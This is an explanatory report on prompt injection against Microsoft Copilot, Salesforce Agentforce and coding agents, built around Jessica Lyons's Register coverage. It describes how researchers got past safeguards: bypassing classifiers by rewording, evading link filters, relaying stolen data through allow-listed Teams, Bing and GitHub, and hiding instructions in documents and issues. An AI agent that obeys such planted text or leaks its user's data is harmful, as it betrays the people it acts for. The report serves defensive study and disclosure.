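# Jessica Lyons's reporting for The Register on prompt injection in AI assistants and agents

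## Who is Jessica Lyons, and what kind of flaw is she reporting on?

Jessica Lyons is the cybersecurity editor of The Register, a technology news site whose publisher is based in London. She has covered flaws including prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to process. For instance, a sentence hidden in a document can make an AI office assistant look up someone's email and pass it to a stranger.

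### Her beat and her stories

Situation Publishing (2022), the site's owner, announced her appointment on 8 March 2022 under the name Jessica Lyons Hardcastle. She had already worked in journalism for more than two decades. She started at alternative weeklies in California, covering subjects including state politics, crime and the environment, then moved into business reporting in 2009 and wrote about clean technology as a freelancer. In 2017 she joined SDxCentral, a news site on enterprise computing, where she became managing editor and eventually covered only security.

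She came to the subject partly by accident. When her previous newsroom was dividing up beats, nobody wanted this one, so she took it as the newcomer. She told the story in CyberWire's *Inside the Media Mind of Jessica Lyons* (2026), a podcast episode taped during the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering in San Francisco. She also said she had been on the beat for about a dozen years, which is hard to reconcile with a 2017 start at SDxCentral, so the figure is probably imprecise.

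Lyons told CyberWire that about three quarters of her work is breaking and daily news, and the rest is planned, more analytical work that grows out of patterns in the daily stories. A researcher's disclosure of a single flaw would normally count as daily news. She prefers to interview security chiefs and threat analysts rather than product managers. To keep stories about familiar kinds of attack fresh, she tries to get specifics such as what the lure was, whom the attackers talked to and who got hurt. She described the 2026 conference as "all agentic AI all the time", referring to AI systems that can act through tools, for example by reading mail, browsing or running commands. But she thought attackers' techniques had changed less than the talk suggested. They still relied on phishing, now with an AI angle, and she was still surprised by how often criminals could get in by phoning a company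 and posing as an employee.

Lyons's posts on the social network Bluesky give some idea of how much of her reporting concerns AI flaws. Between 1 October and 21 November 2025, Lyons (2025) posted 25 times, with 22 posts linking to Register stories. Seven of those stories deal with ransomware, extortion or stolen customer data, including thefts from companies that use Salesforce and an attack on a chain of London preschools. Four deal with hacking by states, two of them about a break-in at the technology company F5. Another is an interview with Esra'a Al Shafei, a digital rights activist who found FinFisher spyware on her own device. The rest range from Android malware to LED Halloween masks that are easy to hijack.

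Only one of the 22, from 24 October, is about prompt injection. Two others involve AI products but describe more conventional attacks. One is about a botnet spreading through clusters of Ray, software for running AI workloads across many machines, and the other is about a bug that could crash browsers including OpenAI's Atlas. Seven weeks is a short period, and her posts may not include everything she wrote. Still, the proportion fits a general security editor who reports on AI flaws as they come up.

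The story of 24 October 2025 is also the only article on prompt injection that her posts tie to her. It concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and an attack that the researcher Adam Logue devised using Mermaid, a text language for drawing diagrams. She shared the article from her own account, among posts of her other work, which suggests that she wrote it. Five posts from the same weeks, about stories on subjects other than prompt injection, are stronger evidence of authorship because they mention her own interviews with researchers tracking a phishing kit (10 October), the former Uber security chief Joe Sullivan (23 October), a researcher on the Ray botnet (18 November), Amazon's security chief (19 November) and a Google analyst on the Salesforce thefts (20 November).

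No confirmed story by Lyons on prompt injection dates from 2023 or 2024. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 13 cases from those two years in which AI products were found to be open to this kind of data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to the iPhone app for Anthropic's Claude in December 2024. Simon Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Lyons's colleague Thomas Claburn covered the subject early for The Register, in an article titled *How prompt injection attacks hijack today's top-end AI*. In a blog note of the same name, dated 26 April 2023, Willison (2023) linked to the article and wrote that Claburn had interviewed him for it by phone.

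This account is based on Lyons's public posts, the researchers' disclosures and coverage by other outlets, not on the full text of her articles. It credits a Register story to The Register when no independent evidence shows who wrote it.

### Instructions and material in one stream

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Copilot, takes in text and produces more text. The software around it joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the document the user wants summarised into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions more weight. These measures help, but they don't create a separate channel for commands, so a model that is good at following instructions may well follow one that appears partway through a document.

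Willison says that models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much it should count. Three Google researchers, Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive, similarly concede in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025) that current designs "do not provide rigorous separation between constituent parts of a prompt". Models are also non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different results on different runs. A planted instruction may fail once and work the next time, so a developer learns little from seeing one attack fail. The weakness has outlasted the models of 2025. In September 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about a new attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on a mode of Anthropic's Claude Code that is supposed to protect users from prompt injection.

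The news site Context explains prompt injection by comparing a chatbot to a chef following a recipe. The chef reaches for the salt and finds a label telling him to ignore his earlier instructions and use poison. A human chef would immediately see that he shouldn't obey the label, but the chatbot can't tell the label from the recipe, so it poisons the meal.

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built site pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, so a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to run it. Programmers took a long time to learn to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Alexander Martin, of Recorded Future News, recalls SQL injection breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian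 government in the 2010s. He reports a warning from Britain's cyber agency that a similar wave may follow if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection. Language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from text that must never count as a command, and people disagree about whether some other design can do the same job.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

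In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that Willison reviewed, gives the example of a customer who asks a car seller's chatbot for a quote and slips in text meant to make it grant a large discount at the seller's expense.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in a document, email, web page or code comment that somebody else's assistant later reads. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, which acts with its user's permissions. Those may cover years of mail and company files. The Copilot attack in Lyons's October 2025 story was an indirect prompt injection.

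Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its maker's rules, for example by producing a recipe for napalm. A jailbreak embarrasses the maker but gives the user what they wanted, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Willison complains that many people now treat the two terms as the same. Developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something awful conclude that it is the model maker's problem and leave their own products vulnerable. His distinction is clearest for indirect injection. Arguing a shop's chatbot out of its instructions could fairly be called either.

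### How a hidden line becomes a leak

Suppose Dana works in an accounts office and has an AI assistant that can open her files and search her mailbox. A supplier she has never dealt with sends her a quotation. Below the price table is a sentence meant for AI assistants, which Dana cannot see because it is in white type on a white page. It tells them to find the newest email about payroll, add its text to the end of a certain web address and show the result as a link labelled "full price list". Dana asks her assistant for a summary of the file.

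The assistant opens the quotation, and the hidden sentence enters the model's input along with the prices. The model treats the sentence as part of its task and calls the mail search. The search works normally because Dana is allowed to read her own mail and the assistant is acting for her. The model then writes an accurate summary and puts the link underneath.

A web address can carry extra text after the name of the site, and whoever runs the site receives that text when a browser requests the page. When Dana clicks the link, the payroll email is recorded on the attacker's server, without anyone guessing a password or installing anything on her computer. Security specialists call this data exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it.

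Real attacks can also produce an accurate summary. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, describes one on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot delivered the summary and asked whether it had been helpful. Answering either yes or no caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory, which then affected later conversations. The paper classes such attacks as "task preserving" because the user still gets the work they asked for, which leaves them very little reason to be suspicious.

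The attack can also work without Dana's click. Many chat programs load images from the web automatically. If the model writes the stolen text into an image's address, the program sends the data out as soon as the answer appears on the screen. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click from the victim. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711; a CVE is a public identifier for a software vulnerability, which lets users track it and check whether they are affected.

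### The lethal trifecta

Dana's assistant had all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data (the payroll email), exposure to untrusted content (the supplier's file) and a way to send data out (the link).

This theft fails if any one of them is missing. Without access to the mailbox, the assistant could have leaked little beyond the quotation, which the attacker wrote. If it had read only documents that Dana wrote, the attacker would have had nowhere to put the sentence. If no link, image or other outgoing request had been available, the model might still have followed the instruction and fetched the email, but the text would have stayed on Dana's screen.

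Users can easily assemble this combination without noticing. An email tool nearly supplies it alone, since a mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the tool may be able to send replies. Willison is more worried about users who connect several tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into AI systems. One tool might read private files, another might read public web pages, and a third might make web requests. Each maker may have built its tool competently, but none of them controls which tools are used together.

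The trifecta describes only data theft. Díaz, Kern and Olive treat "rogue actions" as a separate risk from the disclosure of sensitive data. An agent with permission to delete files or run commands can do damage on a stranger's instructions even if no data leaks. *What is indirect prompt injection and does it work*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, ties the risk to the privilege and autonomy that an organisation gives its AI. A company has low exposure if it uses a model only for drafting text and limited chat, and far more if it lets the model access internal documents and mail or act alone. The piece also advises against taking money from patching and staff training to deal with the new threat, which is similar to Lyons's remark at the conference that basic security hygiene is always going to be an issue.

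Meanwhile, users are giving agents more access. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on a person's own computer and acts on its own initiative.

Willison found that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws on his list, usually by blocking the route through which data had leaked. This stops the leak that the researcher demonstrated, but the model may be as likely as before to follow the next hidden instruction.

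## How did attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot work, and did the fixes hold?

Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Lyons reported it on 24 October 2025. The fix removed the clickable link that carried the stolen emails out. Researchers had got data out of Copilot by other routes before that, and they found more routes in the following year.

Microsoft has more than 80 products called Copilot, according to Johann Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 write-up of a conference talk, published on his blog Embrace The Red. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the workplace assistant, with access to an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. Copilot Personal is the consumer assistant at copilot.microsoft.com. The two have different safeguards, so a flaw in one may not affect the other. GitHub's Copilot coding agent is a separate product.

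### The fake login button

Adam Logue's attack started with an Excel workbook. The first sheet contained plausible financial figures and white text directing Copilot to look at the second sheet before it summarised anything. More white text on the second sheet changed the task in stages until Copilot, instead of summarising, told the user that the document was sensitive and required a login. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* traces the idea to TaskTracker, Microsoft's research on detecting when a model drifts from the task its user set.

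Meanwhile, Copilot used its email search tool to fetch the user's recent messages, then converted a list of them into hexadecimal. This code uses only digits and the letters A to F, is unreadable at a glance, and fits inside a web address. Mermaid, the diagram language, accepts at most 200 characters per line, so the instructions had Copilot split the hexadecimal into lines of 30 characters or fewer.

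Mermaid lets an author style a box in a diagram and attach a link to it. Copilot drew a box that looked like a login button with a padlock emoji, and linked it to Logue's server with the encoded emails in the address. Clicking the button sent the emails to the server. According to BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025), the button then turned into a small window showing whatever the server sent back. Logue had the server send a picture of Microsoft's real login redirect screen. After several seconds the window disappeared from the chat, which removed some of the evidence.

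The attack therefore worked only if the user asked for a summary and then trusted the button enough to click it. An earlier Mermaid attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, didn't need a click because data could leave through remote images, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025).

### Six weeks to a fix, and no bounty

At the DEF CON hacker conference, Logue discussed the problem with staff of the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of security flaws. He sent the full report on 15 August 2025. Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack, and Logue supplied video evidence. Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 8 September and resolved it on 26 September.

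Copilot's diagrams no longer contain working links. This blocks the theft Logue demonstrated but doesn't address the white text or the mailbox search. BeyondMachines doubted that the patch covered every route, but had no test to support this.

Microsoft paid Logue no bounty (a reward for reporting flaws privately) because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the scope of its bounty programme. The developer news site daily.dev, summarising his post, says the product was out of scope "at the time". The rules seem to have changed soon afterwards, since Microsoft awarded Rehberger a bounty on 17 December 2025 for another way of stealing data through the same product.

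### Invisible characters and EchoLeak

Rehberger had stolen emails through Microsoft 365 Copilot more than a year before Logue. His 2024 attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, began with an email or shared document containing instructions that made Copilot search the mailbox for information such as Slack login codes. Copilot then encoded what it found as Unicode tag characters, which mirror the ordinary alphabet but are invisible on screen. These characters were hidden in a harmless-looking link, and when the user clicked it, they were sent to Rehberger's server.

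He reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the ticket the next day as low severity. The company opened an internal case in February, after he demonstrated the whole chain by stealing sales data. By July his demonstration had stopped working, and Copilot no longer seemed to display links. Microsoft didn't answer when he asked how it had fixed the problem. He noted that prompt injection itself was still possible.

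Rehberger had recommended that Microsoft stop displaying hidden characters and, ideally, links. He also recommended that Copilot stop calling tools automatically. That last change could have interrupted Logue's attack at the mailbox search, before it had collected any data to put in a button.

Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak, the zero-click attack, to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack had to get past several safeguards, and Itay Ravia (2025) explains how it did so in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

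Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to spot injected instructions. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a request to the human recipient, with no mention of AI. Copilot also removed external links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation that chat programs turn into formatted text. It missed another form, which puts the address on a separate line. The same trick worked for images, so the user didn't have to click anything.

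The browser also let the Copilot page load images only from an allow-list of sites. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The browser sent the request to Teams, which passed it and the stolen data on to the attacker. Aim Labs had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

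The email still had to reach the model. Copilot looks for material relevant to the user's question, so Aim Labs wrote one long email with sections on subjects such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. An ordinary question about office life could then lead Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim Labs also instructed the supposed recipient never to refer to the email, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

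Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June, and reported no known exploitation against customers. The case study *EchoLeak*, by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral, mentions two changes. Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts. The second change does more than block a route for data to leave, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never reads. But Copilot may then miss outside mail that the user wants it to consider.

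Ravia argued that the attack deserved its own name, "LLM scope violation", for cases where untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data. He thought a precise name would help engineers build specific defences, which Aim Labs was developing. Willison (2025) considered the attack ordinary prompt injection and saw no need for a new name.

### A new feature, a new way out

In September or October 2025, around the time Microsoft removed links from diagrams, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could show a preview of a small web page inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images, but a web page can also request files through its style sheet, the code that sets its appearance. Rehberger used this to load a background image and then a font, which worked more reliably because the allow-list for fonts was looser. By default, users saw the page's code and had to switch to the preview, but Copilot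 opened the preview by itself when the planted instructions asked it to.

In one demonstration, the victim has a shared Word document open and types only "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot follows instructions in the document, finds an email and puts its contents into the address of a font. When the browser requests the font from that address, it leaks the email's contents.

Rehberger reported this on 16 October, less than three weeks after the Mermaid fix. His report is the closest thing to a test of that fix, and the result is mixed. He didn't get links in diagrams working again, but Copilot still followed instructions in an Office document to search the mailbox, as it had for Logue. Microsoft resolved the preview flaw, CVE-2026-24299, on 5 March 2026.

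The booby-trapped Einstein biography described earlier came from the same research. Rehberger combined Copilot's memory with the preview so that Copilot would leak any password the user pasted into a later conversation. Microsoft reported the memory part fixed in December 2025. Rehberger thinks Microsoft probably trained the model to resist such instructions and blocked suspicious incoming content. Such a repair would at least address the model's behaviour, but in EchoLeak, careful wording had already defeated a filter on incoming text.

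### Links that carry a prompt

The security company Varonis found another way to attack Copilot, using links. Many AI services let a web address include a question, so that a link opens the assistant with the question already filled in. An attacker can write the question and send the link to someone else, and when that person opens it, Copilot runs the attacker's text as if the user had typed it.

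Requiring the user to read and approve a prompt that came from a link would address this more directly than better separating the user's request from documents. Separation wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker's words arrive as the request.

*Reprompt*, by Varonis researcher Dolev Taler (2026), describes an attack of this kind on Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. Copilot had a safeguard against putting sensitive data into the web addresses it fetched, but the safeguard covered only the first request, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second. The attacker's server could then reply with more instructions, each requesting something else, and the exchange continued even if the victim closed the tab. The flaw, which Microsoft had patched by March 2026, didn't affect Microsoft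 365 Copilot.

Varonis was surprised to find that the same way in also worked on the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger protection. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise treated text in a link as instructions as well as a search query. One click on such a link could make Copilot find an email and write its title into the address of an image. Microsoft neutralised images in Copilot's answers only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image when the safeguard took effect.

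The request left through Bing, which was on the allow-list and whose image search would fetch a picture from any address, as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. The allow-list that Aim Labs published in its account of EchoLeak already included bing.com, so fixing only the Teams relay would have left this route open. Taler recommends checking every allowed site for services that fetch addresses on request.

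Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), released on 4 June, lists SearchLeak as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft rated it critical. However, Microsoft scored it only 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records a higher score from Microsoft than from the database for EchoLeak, 9.3 against 7.5. These scores are a poor guide to whether Copilot was getting safer.

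The third Varonis attack, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), again targeted Copilot Personal. A prompt in a link normally waited for the user to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the address made it run as soon as the user clicked the link. The prompt could make Copilot search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found by opening web pages. Separately, a page with hidden text could plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says that the company reported the flaws in December 2025, that patches arrived about eight months later, on 18 August 2026, and that the company had seen no evidence of exploitation.

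The researchers learned about the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt couldn't run automatically. Copilot eventually described the setting and the protections meant to disable it. If that was accurate, Microsoft had tried to disable the setting and failed. But a chatbot's account of its own history is weak evidence, and the working attack proves only that the setting was still active.

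### Which repairs held?

In the table, "clicks" means clicks on something the attacker supplied. The attacks through documents and emails also required the victim to use Copilot normally.

| Attack | Product | Way in | Way out | Clicks | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email or shared document | Link with hidden text | One | Links apparently no longer displayed by July 2024 |
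| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image requested through Teams | None | Server-side fix, May 2025 |
| Mermaid button | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Excel workbook | Link in a diagram | One | Diagram links removed, September 2025 |
| HTML preview | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Office document | Font request | None | Fixed March 2026 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Prompt in a link | Web request by Copilot | One | Patched by March 2026 |
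| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Prompt in a link | Image requested through Bing | One | Patched; advisory June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Prompt in a link | Web request by Copilot | One | Patched August 2026 |

None of the researchers describes one of these exploits working again unchanged after its repair. In that narrow sense the fixes held.

Some later attacks defeated existing protections. EchoLeak got past a link filter, and Reprompt got past a check that looked only at the first request. EchoLeak may even have bypassed a patch, since Copilot seemed to stop displaying links after Rehberger's 2024 report, and Aim Labs found a form of link that still worked a few months later. Microsoft never explained the 2024 fix, so the connection is a guess. The HTML preview was more clearly a new route, because it was a recently added feature with its own way of contacting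 the web. Removing links from diagrams did not affect it.

Rehberger makes a good case for still concentrating on blocking the ways data can leave Copilot. He considers outside communication the only part of the lethal trifecta that Microsoft can realistically control in this product, because Copilot is meant to read private data and other people's documents. Having software block every image from an unknown site is also more reliable than depending on the model, since nobody can guarantee that it will always ignore hidden instructions.

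But someone has to find every way data can leave. Rehberger discovered that the allow-lists varied between the places where Copilot runs, such as Word and SharePoint, and that some included test sites and what may have been employees' own domains. He suggests that Microsoft copy a measure used by Google and OpenAI, whose assistants automatically open only addresses already in their search indexes. An address made up to carry a stolen email wouldn't be in the index. He doesn't consider this a complete fix either, because small amounts of data could still get out.

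Blocking the ways data can leave a company also does not prevent some harms. In an early demonstration, Rehberger used a Word document to make Copilot impersonate Microsoft's security software in a scam. The danger was in Copilot's answer to the user, so the attack did not need to send any data outside the company.

### Salesforce had the same trouble

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, went through a similar sequence with its AI agent product, Agentforce. Noma Security reported a flaw called ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025. Companies often put a form for potential customers on their website, which anyone can fill in. Noma hid instructions in the form's description field, which accepts roughly 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). When the agent later processed the entry,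 it followed the instructions and put customer records into a request for an image.

The image request could leave because Salesforce's allow-list included an expired domain, which Noma bought for about $5. Particle's *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk* reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and had begun enforcing lists of trusted addresses by 8 September, before Noma published on 25 September.

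In April 2026, seven months after Salesforce dealt with ForcedLeak, another company, Capsule Security, disclosed that text an outsider entered in a public lead form could still take over an Agentforce agent. This time the agent sent the customer data out by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). The ForcedLeak fix checked web addresses, which doesn't stop email, so the new attack didn't have to defeat it.

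Capsule also found a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The news site Claw Times reports that Microsoft's January 2026 patch did not fully prevent data theft, but Security Boulevard describes the flaw simply as patched. The Claw Times claim needs better support than one small site.

According to Claw Times, Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described". It also made human confirmation the default for agent actions that involve email. This still controls only what the agent sends, but it is much broader than blocking a single address because it applies whatever text prompted the agent to write. Its value depends on whether the employee reads the message before approving it.

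## What happened with coding agents, and were users told?

Users mostly weren't told. In the two cases that drew the most criticism, the vendors changed their products but issued no CVE, and users got a late notice or none. Google, Anthropic and Amazon issued CVEs for other flaws in their coding agents in June 2026.

### Why coding agents raise the stakes

A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. Developers download other people's code, and on GitHub, where many keep their projects, outsiders can file an "issue", such as a bug report, or open a "pull request", which proposes a change. The agent often also has access to keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use a cloud account or a paid service in its owner's name. Such an agent has the whole lethal trifecta and can also run commands.

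Many projects run agents through GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job when something happens in the project. A stranger who files an issue can therefore both start the agent and supply the text it reads. By contrast, every attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot required the victim to use Copilot or click a link first. Microsoft (2026) advises treating a GitHub Actions job that runs an agent as high-risk if it handles strangers' text and also has access to keys, file-reading tools or outside communication.

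Microsoft's researchers had seen people trying this in public projects. In one attempt, an attacker filed an issue disguised as a feature request and got an AI bot to add hidden malicious code to a documentation page. If the maintainers had accepted the change, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The attacker was working on a copy of a well-known project, probably to test the method, so real readers may never have been at risk.

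An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, reached real users. Cline's makers had a Claude agent sorting incoming issues on GitHub. According to Krebs on Security, the attack began with a prompt injection and ended with OpenClaw installed, with full access, on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

### Amazon Q Developer

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's coding assistant. Its extension for the editor VS Code had been downloaded more than a million times when Johann Rehberger examined it. Q asked for approval before running some commands but classed others as harmless and ran them without asking. Rehberger showed that an attacker could exploit this to take over a developer's computer by hiding instructions in a project's files.

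Rehberger reported the flaw on 4 July 2025, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, fixed it on 17 July. Amazon asked him to delay publishing for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE, but then decided not to, because the attack "first requires system compromise". In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger wrote that he didn't know what AWS meant by this, and that he found it alarming that customers would not hear about such a serious flaw.

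AWS's reason is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's demonstration, in which a developer has a stranger's project on their computer and asks Q to explain a file in it. Nobody has broken into the computer beforehand, unless the file's presence counts as a break-in. Rehberger also noted that Microsoft had issued CVE-2025-53773 for a GitHub Copilot flaw with the same consequences.

AWS told customers about the problem on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks after the fix. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), bulletin AWS-2025-019, said that the attack on Q needed an open chat and "intentional access to a malicious file", whereas AWS had previously said that it needed a compromised system. The new description is more accurate, but looking at unfamiliar files is a large part of what people use a coding assistant for, and a developer who asks what a file does hasn't agreed to carry out the instructions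 in it.

The bulletin also covered a second flaw in Q, which could leak data, and a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor. AWS fixed the second Q flaw on 29 July and the Kiro flaw on 1 August. All the fixes made the software ask for approval before acting, but in Kiro this applies only in Supervised mode, although the flaw had also affected the more independent Autopilot mode. AWS assigned no CVE, but it listed the affected versions and told users to upgrade, so anyone who read the bulletin had the essential information.

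AWS did issue CVE-2025-8217 for the same extension over a separate incident that July. Someone had planted a prompt in the extension's code telling the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. AWS had distributed the tampered code, whereas Rehberger's instructions were in a project the developer had opened.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on agents from three companies. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him develop it. He called it Comment and Control, after "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. The Register covered it the same day, as Logan Kelly noted on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Whether Lyons wrote that story is unconfirmed.

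The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks; and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues that people assign to it. Text in a pull request or issue made each agent find credentials and post them on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them without needing a server.

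Anthropic's and Google's agents could start without any action from the victim. Someone on the project had to assign the issue to Copilot Agent, but GitHub's page didn't display the malicious part, so that person would see only an innocent request. GitHub had also given Copilot Agent the most protection. It withheld keys from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's work for keys, and limited the sites it could contact. Guan got past all three measures and sent the credentials out through GitHub, which the agent was allowed to contact, much as stolen data had left Microsoft 365 Copilot through Teams and Bing.

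Not every project that used these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of the project. Some projects override this default, according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's post.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties.

| Agent | Bounty | Response |
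|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| Copilot Agent | $500 | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic paid the least, for a flaw it scored at 9.4 out of 10. It received the report in October 2025 and paid in November, five months before Guan published. GitHub paid in March 2026. None of the companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory by the time The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* appeared.

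Guan doubted that the fixes would last. He told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's agent still had the same tools as before, and that a reworded attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle. He hadn't attempted a full bypass. He advised giving an agent only the tools its job requires, since an attacker can usually find a substitute for any one command a vendor blocks.

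He got some support two weeks later, on 29 April, when Microsoft reported to Anthropic that a related product, Claude Code's GitHub Action, could leak the same kind of key. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands but not the one that reads files. It fixed the problem in six days, again by blocking specific things, this time a set of sensitive files.

### The argument over disclosure

Developers often "pin" a tool, staying on one version so that an update can't break their work. Guan complains that people who had pinned a vulnerable version of these agents had no way to find out. Companies use scanners that compare installed software with published CVEs, and these scanners can't flag a flaw that has no CVE.

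Stolen keys are another reason to tell users, even those who update at once. A fix prevents further thefts, but a stolen key keeps working until its owner replaces it, and an owner who has heard nothing has no reason to do so. Guan suggested that Copilot Agent's users check the issues they had already assigned to it for hidden text, which few would think to do without a notice.

In their replies to researchers and later advisories, the vendors point out that updates usually arrive automatically. Claude Code updates itself unless the user has chosen otherwise, Google's GitHub Action runs the latest version of Gemini CLI by default, and the component that powers Amazon Q updates itself unless the network blocks it. Automatic updates protect most users better than an advisory they might never read, but they don't help people who have pinned a version, who are the users Guan is worried about.

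Another reply is that the vendor had already warned users. Anthropic told Guan that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and expanded the security advice in its documentation. GitHub called his finding a "previously identified architectural limitation". In November 2025, Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in its coding tool Antigravity, making them ineligible for bounties, Willison reported. Google said it was working on fixes.

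A frank warning helps someone deciding whether to install a tool. But someone who installed it last year is unlikely to reread the documentation, and wouldn't learn from a general warning that a researcher has stolen keys from the version they are running. Anthropic's warning is also awkward for this product, which is meant to examine code that other people have submitted.

AWS mainly argues that the user chose to trust the content. This has some merit, because a developer who downloads and runs a malicious program is in trouble with or without an AI assistant. But agreeing to let an assistant read a file is a much smaller decision than letting the file's author run commands, and AWS itself fixed Q by having it ask users about those commands.

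Prompt injection also fits poorly into many vendors' rules for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for such reports. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Policies generally covered unauthorised access to data but often excluded jailbreaking. A vendor could plausibly put an attack like Guan's in either category, since the attacker uses words to manipulate a model and obtains someone's keys.

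The Next Web says there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. That explains some hesitation, but Microsoft had issued CVEs for EchoLeak and GitHub Copilot in 2025 under the existing system.

### The CVEs of 2026

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's disclosure. The advisory covered different flaws from his and credited researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security. When Gemini CLI ran as an automatic job, it trusted the settings in whatever project it was working on. In a mode that lets the agent act without approval, it also ignored the details of the owner's allow-list, so a project that permitted one harmless command could permit any command. Google acknowledged that prompt injection could exploit this to run an attacker's code. The flaws received the maximum severity score of 10.

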